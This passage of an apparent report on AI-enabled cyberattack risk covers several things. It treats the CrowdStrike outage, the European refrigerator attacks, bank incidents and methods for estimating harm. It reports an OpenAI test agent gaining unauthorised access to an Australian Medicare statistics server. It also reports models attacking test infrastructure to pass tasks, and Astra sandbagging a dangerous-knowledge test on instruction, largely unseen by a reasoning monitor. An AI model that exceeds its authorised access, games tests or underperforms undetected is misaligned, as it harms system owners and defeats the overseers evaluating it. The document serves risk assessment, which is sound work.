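AISI helped the model a lot at the start by directing it to attack and placing it inside the network, so it didn't have to break in, but gave it no help after that. As on The Last Ones, nobody defended the network and alerts carried no penalty. A completed run is good evidence that a model can get from a foothold to industrial equipment and carry out an attack there, but no evidence about whether a plant's staff would notice, take over by hand and repair the damage. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reports that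 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has warned of AI-boosted attacks on critical national infrastructure within two years. The Cooling Tower result makes his forecast more plausible, but a range without staff can't confirm it.

### One faulty update

An accident in July 2024 came close to an experiment nobody could ethically run, switching off thousands of hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, part of which runs in the core of Windows so that it can watch everything else on the machine. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, the company sent out a small file of new rules for detecting attacks. One rule required Falcon to check a 21st value when the program supplied only 20. Falcon read outside the memory set aside for those values and crashed, which also crashed Windows. Many computers crashed again whenever they restarted.

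CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but on many of the others, someone had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file. Staff often had to find a recovery key for the encrypted disk first. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July.

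Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, some American emergency call centres lost their computer systems, and hospitals postponed operations. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. In England, most family doctors' practices had trouble with a shared appointment and records system. The National Health Service said practices could use paper records and handwritten prescriptions.

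This small share of computers caused so much trouble because CrowdStrike's customers include many large organisations that other people depend on. Sharing a supplier also makes failures coincide. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has an independent 1% chance of losing its computers on a given day. On average, one hospital a day loses its computers, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all 100 instead rely on one program that fails on 1% of days, the average is still one hospital a day, but all 100 lose their computers on the same day and can't take each other's patients.

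Recovery depended on the customer as well as the supplier. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other large US airlines that used CrowdStrike recovered sooner. They all received the same faulty file, so the difference probably came from the airlines' other systems and how well their staff could work around them. Delta and Microsoft have disagreed about who was to blame for Delta's slow recovery.

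The outage is much weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. CrowdStrike's own staff sent the update, so the accident doesn't show how hard it would be for an outsider to take over the company's update system. A successful attacker could also do more damage. The faulty file left data intact, and CrowdStrike quickly published a working fix, whereas an attacker could erase disks and sabotage backups before anyone understood the problem. But crashing every computer at once would reveal the attacker's access, which might be more useful if kept secret. The intruders who altered SolarWinds' software in 2020 could have reached thousands of organisations, but they used their access to spy.

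### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an AI agent had that kind of quiet access to an Australian government server, although nobody had sent it there to spy. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine, as part of an internal test run without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

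OpenAI told the government that the agent had found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without using an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent also saw non-public aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, taken credentials, deleted data or set up lasting access.

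| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
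| 24 September | The government makes it public |

OpenAI therefore knew for about four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from breach to notice because it starts from 18 June, the date of the breach in US time. The government also lost time, because nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours.

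The agent gained unauthorised access but did not interrupt service. Neither OpenAI nor the government has reported any effect on Medicare's payments or patients' care. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said current evidence showed no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An agent that can run instructions on a statistics server might be able to take the statistics offline, which would inconvenience researchers. To stop payments, it would need control of the systems that process claims. Nobody has reported that the agent in this incident reached those systems.

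The delay still matters for the risk of disruption. Patients and doctors would notice within hours if Medicare stopped paying, but no one in the government noticed the agent for 12 weeks. A hostile intruder could use that time to learn how a service works and where its backups are.

### Supermarket refrigerators

The attackers who spoiled food across Europe in the autumn of 2026 needed much less preparation. A supermarket's refrigeration controller is a small industrial control system, and in many stores it was accessible from the internet. Anyone who broke into it already controlled the machine they needed, and they only had to know that frozen food spoils when it gets warm.

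The October attack on French supermarkets happened overnight. Inside Retail's *What France’s fridge hack means for Australian supermarkets* reports that one retail group had trouble at about 300 stores, where temperatures reached 50°C. According to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*, the attack on a store near Bordeaux probably began around 11 p.m., the heat set off the sprinklers, and a delivery driver found the stockroom flooded at 4 a.m. The head of the Intermarché chain estimated that it lost tens of millions of euros in one day.

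A second wave followed on 2 November in Belgium, Sweden, Ireland and several other countries. The damage varied a lot. TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators* reports that 23 stores of the Swedish chain ICA had problems, and eight of them had to throw food away. ICA's central computer systems were unaffected because these stores had connected their refrigerators outside the company's managed network. In Athens, somebody set a butcher's refrigeration unit to 150°C. A technician took two hours to regain control, and the meat didn't spoil. Outlook India's *From France To Sweden* points out that a setting of 50°C doesn't show that the food reached that temperature.

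Discovering the problem quickly mattered more than repairing it quickly, because technicians couldn't make spoiled meat safe to sell. They could disconnect a refrigerator from the network and set it by hand, and the Belgian chain Delhaize soon had its stores fully open again.

Nobody has shown that AI played any part in these attacks, though it remains possible because the attackers are unidentified. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reported on 4 November that experts had no evidence of AI and blamed exposed controllers, outdated software and weak or default passwords. An agent could probably have found such controllers and changed their settings, but an ordinary script could have done the same. The security company Forescout found almost 13,000 signs of refrigeration systems exposed to the internet, in 99 countries.

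The title of ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C* suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on keeping attackers out. A manufacturer can build in a maximum temperature that nobody can change remotely. The attackers reportedly switched some units to defrost and kept them there. Freezers have to defrost sometimes, so the controller would also need to stop each defrost after a fixed time.

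### Thefts, bugs and precautions at banks

In October, several large South Korean banks disclosed breaches that exposed customers' loan applications and contact details. President Lee Jae-myung said there were signs of AI use in some of the breaches, according to The News International's *South Korea orders emergency probe after AI-powered cyberattacks target major banks*, but the authorities did not name the tools. The FBI later cited attacks on South Korean financial institutions in its warning about ARTEX, so AI probably played a role in at least some cases. The reported harm was data theft, and the banks kept operating.

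India's CERT-In has warned of AI-assisted attacks that abuse trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). These attackers need the payment system to keep working because they steal through it.

The most visible interruption was apparently an accident. On 16 November, thousands of Americans had trouble with online banking, and some people on X called it a cyberattack. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and said there was no evidence of an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Are US Banks Under Cyberattack?*. *Bank Glitches And A Massive Cyberattack Put Americans’ Money And Personal Data* (Hill, 2026) reports that Chase's transactions were back to normal the same evening. While the bug lasted, it could also delay payments between Chase's customers and people at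 other banks.

Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026) reports that an attack on the French bank BRED on 1 December exposed customers' personal data and account numbers. The bank then shut down its own website and app, and began restoring them two days later. Despite its headline, the article gives no evidence that AI was involved in the attack.

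### When one bank's trouble spreads

None of these incidents stopped a country's payments, but central banks worry that a future one could. On 15 October Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a bankers' meeting in Bangkok that AI now posed a "systemic risk" to the global financial system, meaning a risk that trouble at one institution could spread until the whole system stops working properly. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) reports that she argued banks can no longer assume they will keep attackers out, so they need ways to restore their core services after a successful attack, planned "end-to-end across the financial system".

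Disruption can spread across banks in several ways. A bank that can't send payments leaves other banks waiting for money, as Chase's bug did on a small scale. Banks also share suppliers. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, notes that many firms could have trouble at the same time if an attacker got into a supplier they all use, or if somebody switched off a service they share as a precaution. And if one bank's app stops working and rumours spread, people may withdraw money from banks that have no problem.

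Breeden describes what an attack could do, but doesn't estimate how likely one is. The Bank of England said in July that it was unclear whether better AI favoured attackers or defenders, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). In the November edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank judges that AI is making cyber and operational risks more prominent. It also describes the UK financial system as resilient, but mainly because the system had coped with recent market swings, which is little evidence of how it would cope with a paralysed bank.

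The argument that damage would be limited depends on backups and recovery. Breeden wants banks to consider "bare metal" systems, which are completely separate from a bank's main computers and can take over core services if those fail. But a backup that shares weaknesses with the main system, such as the same software or passwords, gives much less protection than it appears to. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance in a given year of stopping a bank's main system, and the same chance of stopping its backup. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%, or once in 400 years on average. If half the attacks that stop the main system also stop the backup, the chance is at least 2.5%, or once in 40 years.

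Backups can fail in other ways. One that copies every change within seconds will also copy an attacker's deletions, so a bank needs older copies that nobody can alter, and it has to practise restoring them. Customers of ConnectWise's backup service lost access to it just after an intrusion, when they were most likely to need it.

Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has argued that AI tools can also help firms map their systems and find dependencies they would otherwise miss. A bank might find, for example, that its main system and its backup rely on the same supplier. But banks will probably have to update their software more often as AI models find more flaws. The Bank warned in July that these updates can themselves cause disruption, and the CrowdStrike outage shows how large that disruption can be. Suppliers can reduce the risk by updating a few customers first.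 If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the computers it eventually crashed and then waited an hour, the file might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Suppliers may not have time to do this with an urgent security fix, and the delay on new packages has the same problem.

The clinic can use paper as a cheap separate system. Each evening the receptionist prints the next day's appointments with the patients' phone numbers, and an intruder can't delete the printout. It would get the clinic through a day or two without its server, but it would be much less useful after a month because it doesn't include test results.

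## What evidence would show how great the risk is

The clinic's evening printout costs a few sheets of paper, so the receptionist can justify it without knowing how likely an attack is. Paying the technician to come every day instead of once a week would cost thousands of dollars a year. To judge whether that is worth it, the clinic needs some idea of how much harm attacks are likely to do. A simple estimate multiplies four factors:

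expected harm in a year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

If 200 attackers each try to break into 1,000 small businesses a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $3,000 of damage per success, the expected harm is $30 million a year. The risk AI adds is the difference between the expected harm with AI and without it. If AI doubled the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and their chance of success, the expected harm would rise eightfold, to $240 million a year, even if each break-in did no more damage than before.

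It makes sense to estimate the risk separately for each kind of attack and add the results, because a national payments failure could cost far more than a break-in at a shop. The factors in the estimate also affect one another. For example, more attempts attract more attention, which may make defenders patch faster and lower the chance of success.

### Which factors anyone has measured

| Factor | Evidence that informs it | Main weakness |
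|---|---|---|
| Actors | Banned accounts, exposed control panels, arrests | One person may run many accounts, and several people may share one tool |
| Attempts per actor | Decoy servers, traffic filters, attackers' own records | Good records exist for only a few campaigns |
| Chance of success | Benchmarks, cyber ranges, records of real campaigns | Test targets differ from real ones |
| Harm per success | Victims' losses, insurance claims, recovery times | Few victims publish their losses, and fewer know whether AI played a part |

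The number of actors and the harm per success have the least evidence. Google's John Hultquist told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, counting the attackers who use AI would only give the total number of attackers. It would be more useful to know how many people attack only because AI makes it possible, but nobody has published that number. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports an FBI statement that researchers found more than 1,600 control panels for the hacking program ARTEX exposed to the internet in early November. That count may include panels belonging to legitimate security testers, and it would leave out careful attackers, who would not expose theirs.

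Harm is hard to measure even in the well-documented Cairn campaign against online shops, where it is unclear how much data the hacker stole, if any.

Most research concerns the chance of success, which is the easiest factor to study in a laboratory. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that a low chance of success hardly protects anyone when attempts cost almost nothing. But this applies only if attackers don't care which targets they break into. The chance of success matters much more for a spy who wants access to one ministry, because breaking into a thousand clinics wouldn't make up for failing there.

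### A precise score and a vague estimate

Suppose a benchmark finds that an agent breaks into 30% of websites like the clinic's, and the researchers have run it enough times to be almost certain that the true rate is between 27% and 33%. Suppose also that each attacker makes 100 attempts a year and that each success costs the victim $5,000. But nobody knows whether 100 people or 10,000 will use the agent this way.

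| Attackers | Harm if 27% of attempts succeed | Harm if 30% succeed | Harm if 33% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $13.5 million | $15 million | $16.5 million |
| 1,000 | $135 million | $150 million | $165 million |
| 10,000 | $1.35 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.65 billion |

Uncertainty in the benchmark changes the risk estimate by 10% in either direction, while uncertainty about the number of attackers changes it by a factor of ten. If the two are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 10.02. A perfect benchmark would reduce that only to 10, whereas a rough survey that counted attackers to within a factor of three would reduce it to about 3.

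The benchmark's margin of error also doesn't account for differences between the test and the real world. In the Cairn campaign, about 8% of attempts succeeded. If the success rate against real clinics were 8% instead of 30%, the harm would be almost three-quarters lower, and running the benchmark more times would not reveal the discrepancy.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
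|---|---|---|
| Single-task benchmark | Whether a model has a particular skill, and how fast models improve | Whether a model can combine skills against a live target |
| Cyber range | Whether an agent can connect many steps | How it would do on networks unlike the simulated one |
| Trial of people with and without AI | How much AI adds to what people could already do | What a criminal could do after months of practice |
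| Incident investigation | What happened in one real attack | How common such attacks are |
| Threat-intelligence report | What attackers are trying, across many victims | Attacks that nobody noticed |
| Developer's own test | What a model can do before release, without filters | Whether an independent tester would get the same result |

AI can add to the risk by helping a person carry out an attack or by carrying it out itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "uplift" and the second "autonomy". It measures autonomy by having agents attack simulated systems from start to finish, and uplift with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden text. Because the model solves these challenges by itself, its score shows that it has skills a person might use, but doesn't measure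 how much the person would gain. An expert may already have the same skills, and a beginner may not understand the model's answer well enough to use it.

A trial directly measures how much AI helps by giving it to some people and comparing them with others who have only ordinary tools. AISI has done this in biology. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for recreating a virus.

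*CyberSecEval 3* (2024) describes a cyber security trial in which 62 Meta employees attacked practice systems with and without help from the company's Llama 3 model. The model gave them no statistically significant advantage. Models have improved a lot since then, and the trial was small. If AI raised people's success rate from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

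### Scores that are too high or too low

Models can do well on a test because they have seen the answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. OpenAI thinks that exposure to old flaws during training may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, which dated from 2023, but then recalled another flaw, from 2024, and used that one to take control.

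OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had given it. Astra may have earned its perfect score because answers had leaked into its training data, but such leaks can't explain most of its improvement over Sol.

Agents can also pass by cheating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Passing this way overstates an agent's skill at the assigned task, but it may reveal a more worrying skill at attacking infrastructure. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were also trying to cheat on a test.

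Grading software also makes mistakes. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of how well AI agents find flaws in browser engines, did not reliably detect whether an agent had found the assigned flaw. OpenAI added a second AI agent to audit each attempt.

Many cyber ranges have no defenders, so they don't test whether an agent can avoid being noticed. This could matter a lot. Before Astra's release, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous cyber abilities, gave it a set of short challenges. Astra's average success rate was 100% both in finding and exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks, but only 52% in evading detection. Agents were also noisy in the AgentCyberRange tests by Liu and colleagues.

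Other problems make models look weaker than they are. An agent may fail because the researchers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. GPT-5.5's success rate on AgentCyberRange's web applications rose from 16.1% to 33.0% when the researchers told it which pages were vulnerable and to what kind of attack. A real attacker would seldom have such hints, but the comparison suggests that much of the difficulty lay in knowing where to look, which better tools might make easier. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound for this reason.

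A model could also fail a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI did not report that Astra does this unprompted, but it concludes that testers probably couldn't catch it reliably if it did. A low score from a model like this is therefore less reassuring than the same score from an older one.

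### AISI's trend in task length

To measure progress, AISI estimates how long each of its cyber tasks would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This "time horizon" was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

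At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed every task of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may already have been below the trend, which would explain part of the gap. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether the two new models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

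These numbers have a narrow basis. The tasks are self-contained exercises, such as working out what a program does without its source code. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks last eight hours or more, and the longest lasts 12. Because the newest models complete nearly all of them, the test can't distinguish a horizon of 12 hours from one of 12 days.

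AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. In its cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million, and it finds that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Results under the 2.5-million-token limit therefore understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

The trend before Mythos Preview doesn't depend on any single model. If AISI leaves one out, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software engineering data give a similar figure of 4.2 months, but this is only partly independent evidence because many of the same models appear in both datasets.

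The cyber-range results, including the OpenAI model's reported success in December, are consistent with continued rapid progress, but they don't provide a new doubling time. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests, which would make the next results more informative about real companies.

Even a perfectly measured trend would help estimate only one of the four factors. The trend also matters more for some targets than for others. If an expert needs two days to break into the clinic, a model that can already do two days' work gains little there from doubling the length of work it can do. But each further doubling could matter a great deal for an attack on a power company that would take an expert six months.

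### Where AI saves an attacker the most

A long time horizon helps an attacker only if the model can do the parts of an attack that were difficult or expensive. Google DeepMind based an evaluation method on this idea in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). Its researchers examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. They divided each kind into stages, from choosing a target to achieving the final goal, and asked which stages required the most resources and how far AI could reduce that requirement. They then wrote 50 test challenges based on this analysis.

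Suppose an attack on the clinic costs $1,000: $50 to find the site, $600 to find a flaw and build an exploit, $150 to stay hidden inside, and $200 to sell the records. An AI system that finds sites for free saves the attacker 5%. One that makes exploits 90% cheaper saves 54%, bringing the total to $460. After that, even a free exploit would save only another $60, because hiding and selling now make up about three-quarters of the cost. Scores on an exploit-writing benchmark could therefore keep rising for years while the clinic's risk barely changed.

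The framework paper found that existing tests neglected how attackers hide and keep their access. Zhuo and colleagues likewise note that benchmarks leave out how attackers chain exploits and control the machines they have taken over. Astra's weaker result on evasion suggests that hiding may still be one of the more demanding stages of an attack.

DeepMind concluded that the models of early 2025 were unlikely, on their own, to give attackers breakthrough abilities. Models have changed too much since then to rely on that conclusion now, but DeepMind's method still applies.

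The French non-profit SaferAI tried to quantify such an analysis in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It modelled nine kinds of attack, divided each into steps, and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm they do. These are essentially the four factors in the equation.

Experts estimated the inputs by looking at an AI system's scores on two cyber benchmarks and judging how much the system would help an attacker. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, then see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own. SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts. A computer then picked a value at random from the estimates for each input, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times to produce a range of possible harm. The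 results suggested that AI generally makes attacks faster, more effective and able to reach more targets.

Disagreements between experts grow quickly in a model like this, which multiplies four factors. If one expert's estimate of each factor is twice another's, their final estimates differ by a factor of 16. If their disagreements are independent, so that one expert is higher on some factors and lower on others, the typical gap is closer to a factor of four. The wide range is useful because it shows readers how little the experts know. But simulated experts could make it misleadingly narrow, since copies of the same language model may agree only because they share the same mistakes.

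Estimating an attacker's success from a benchmark score also requires judgement, and experiments have not tested most of these judgements. SaferAI's estimates are more useful for showing which factors most affect the total than for predicting losses in dollars.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

A developer has to judge a model before anyone has had the chance to misuse it. OpenAI does this with its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability levels that require stronger safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level for cyber security. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first model to do so.

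A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find flaws in many well-protected systems that people rely on and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" (those whose owners have added strong protections) when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's most relevant evidence comes from tests of Astra on a widely used browser and operating system. Its experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. With up to 64 sub-agents, Astra took 29 hours to find new flaws in the browser and build a working attack. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra gained full administrator rights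 from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

Irregular's independent tests support part of this. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened". The definition also requires success against many hardened systems, and OpenAI has described only two of its own expert-led tests in any detail.

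Outsiders can check only some of this. OpenAI has reported the flaws to the software's makers, who can confirm that they are real. Researchers with special access can rerun the public benchmarks, but the ordinary version of Astra refuses such work. OpenAI is withholding the names of the products, their exact settings and the details of the exploits. This is sensible while the flaws remain unfixed, but it prevents anyone else from judging how well protected the targets were. Publishing these details after the fixes would resolve much of the uncertainty.

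OpenAI could have set the threshold for the designation too high, because the designation required it to delay parts of Astra's development, or too low, because the designation was an impressive claim to make about a new product.

The Critical level concerns the chance of success against difficult targets, not how many attackers will get a model at that level or what they would do with it. OpenAI has considered three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial systems, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. It has not published a probability for any of them.

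### Mandiant in March, Google in November

Reports on real attacks avoid the problem of artificial targets. In March, Google's Mandiant judged in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that 2025 was not a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". It based this on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, in which the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. Mandiant did find some use of AI, including malware that queried a language model while it ran.

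In November, Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time", as Help Net Security quotes it. The two statements are compatible because they cover different years and because "direct result" is a demanding standard, which a breach that AI only made faster or cheaper would not meet. In the same report, Google also described intrusion methods as unchanged, with attackers still relying on stolen credentials and unpatched systems.

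Google's finding should therefore raise estimates of what attackers can automate more than estimates of harm. It concerned a single system, exploit_agent, which may have been only an early trial. India's cyber-security agency has better evidence that attacks have become faster. According to Hindustan Times, the agency found that AI hacking kits cut the time from break-in to damage "from days to a few hours".

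Speed alone doesn't show that AI was responsible for an attack. Often one criminal group breaks into a system and another uses the access. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. He attributes this to closer cooperation, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Someone who knew only how fast the hand-over was might easily have attributed it to an AI agent.

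Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's count of the flaws attackers exploited, which was 141 between January and August 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds. If these totals include the zero-days that Google counts each month, the number of n-days exploited rose from roughly 2.6 a month to 6.6. Google thinks AI tools may have caused the increase but has not shown that they did.

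Only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had been seen in attacks. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740 over the same period. A large increase in known flaws can therefore come with a much smaller increase in the number attackers use, which is a reason for caution when an AI company announces how many flaws its model has found.

The flaws that AI finds may be more attractive to attackers than average, though. Half of the flaws that Google attributes to AI let an attacker run commands on the target, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at sensitive software. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were using it within four days of the flaw's publication.

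### Attacks that nobody caught

These reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed. Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on Mandiant's investigations, activity on Google's Gemini models and its own research. An attacker who runs a Chinese model on a private computer doesn't appear in Gemini's records, and a victim who never hires Mandiant may not appear in any of these sources. Intruders sometimes stay hidden for nearly 400 days, according to Kutscher, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Investigators may therefore find no record of how the attack began or whether an agent carried it out.

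Researchers can compare two incomplete lists of campaigns by AI agents to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose one security company knows of 40 campaigns and another knows of 30, with six on both lists. The second company has found six of the first one's 40, or 15%. If it has also found 15% of all campaigns, there are about 200 in total, and the two companies have seen only 64 of them.

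Two companies could estimate the total number of campaigns, including those neither has found, from how much their lists of detected campaigns overlap. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the two companies find campaigns independently. If both mostly catch careless attackers, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The companies would also have to share their lists before reading each other's reports.

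### What should change the estimate

Some observations would be better evidence of the risk than another benchmark record. The thresholds below are rough judgements, set far enough from present figures that chance would be unlikely to explain crossing them.

| Observation | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited each month, now about 18 | More than 35 for six months, without better detection | A return to 2025's rate of about 11 |
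| Investigated breaches that would have failed without AI | More than 10% | Less than 1% |
| Full attacks on a range with active defenders | At least 5 successes in 20 runs | None in 20 runs by a model that succeeds without defenders |
| Trial with 200 beginners in each group | AI at least doubles the success rate | No clear difference |
| Independent tests on fully hardened targets | Successes against several different products | No success after months of well-funded attempts |
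| Average loss from a breach by AI agents | Tens of thousands of dollars | A few hundred dollars |

None of this evidence would be conclusive. An agent that fails in all 20 runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, which would be enough for someone attacking a thousand companies. Investigators of an attack would also have to judge what the attacker could have done without AI, and they may disagree. They could reduce the guesswork by checking whether the attacker had managed anything similar before.

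The factors can also move in opposite directions. If AI helps thousands of beginners break into small websites, the number of successful attacks will rise while the average harm per success falls. Reporting only one of these numbers could make the situation look much better or worse than it is.

Harm per success may be the easiest factor to estimate more accurately, because many victims already add up their losses for insurers or shareholders. Researchers could start with the PaperCut campaign. If the 12 organisations whose whole networks the agents controlled lost $500,000 each, and the other 383 lost $2,000 each, the average loss would be about $17,000, and the 12 would account for almost nine-tenths of the total. A survey that missed those 12 would put the average at $2,000, so researchers would need to get figures from nearly all the victims.
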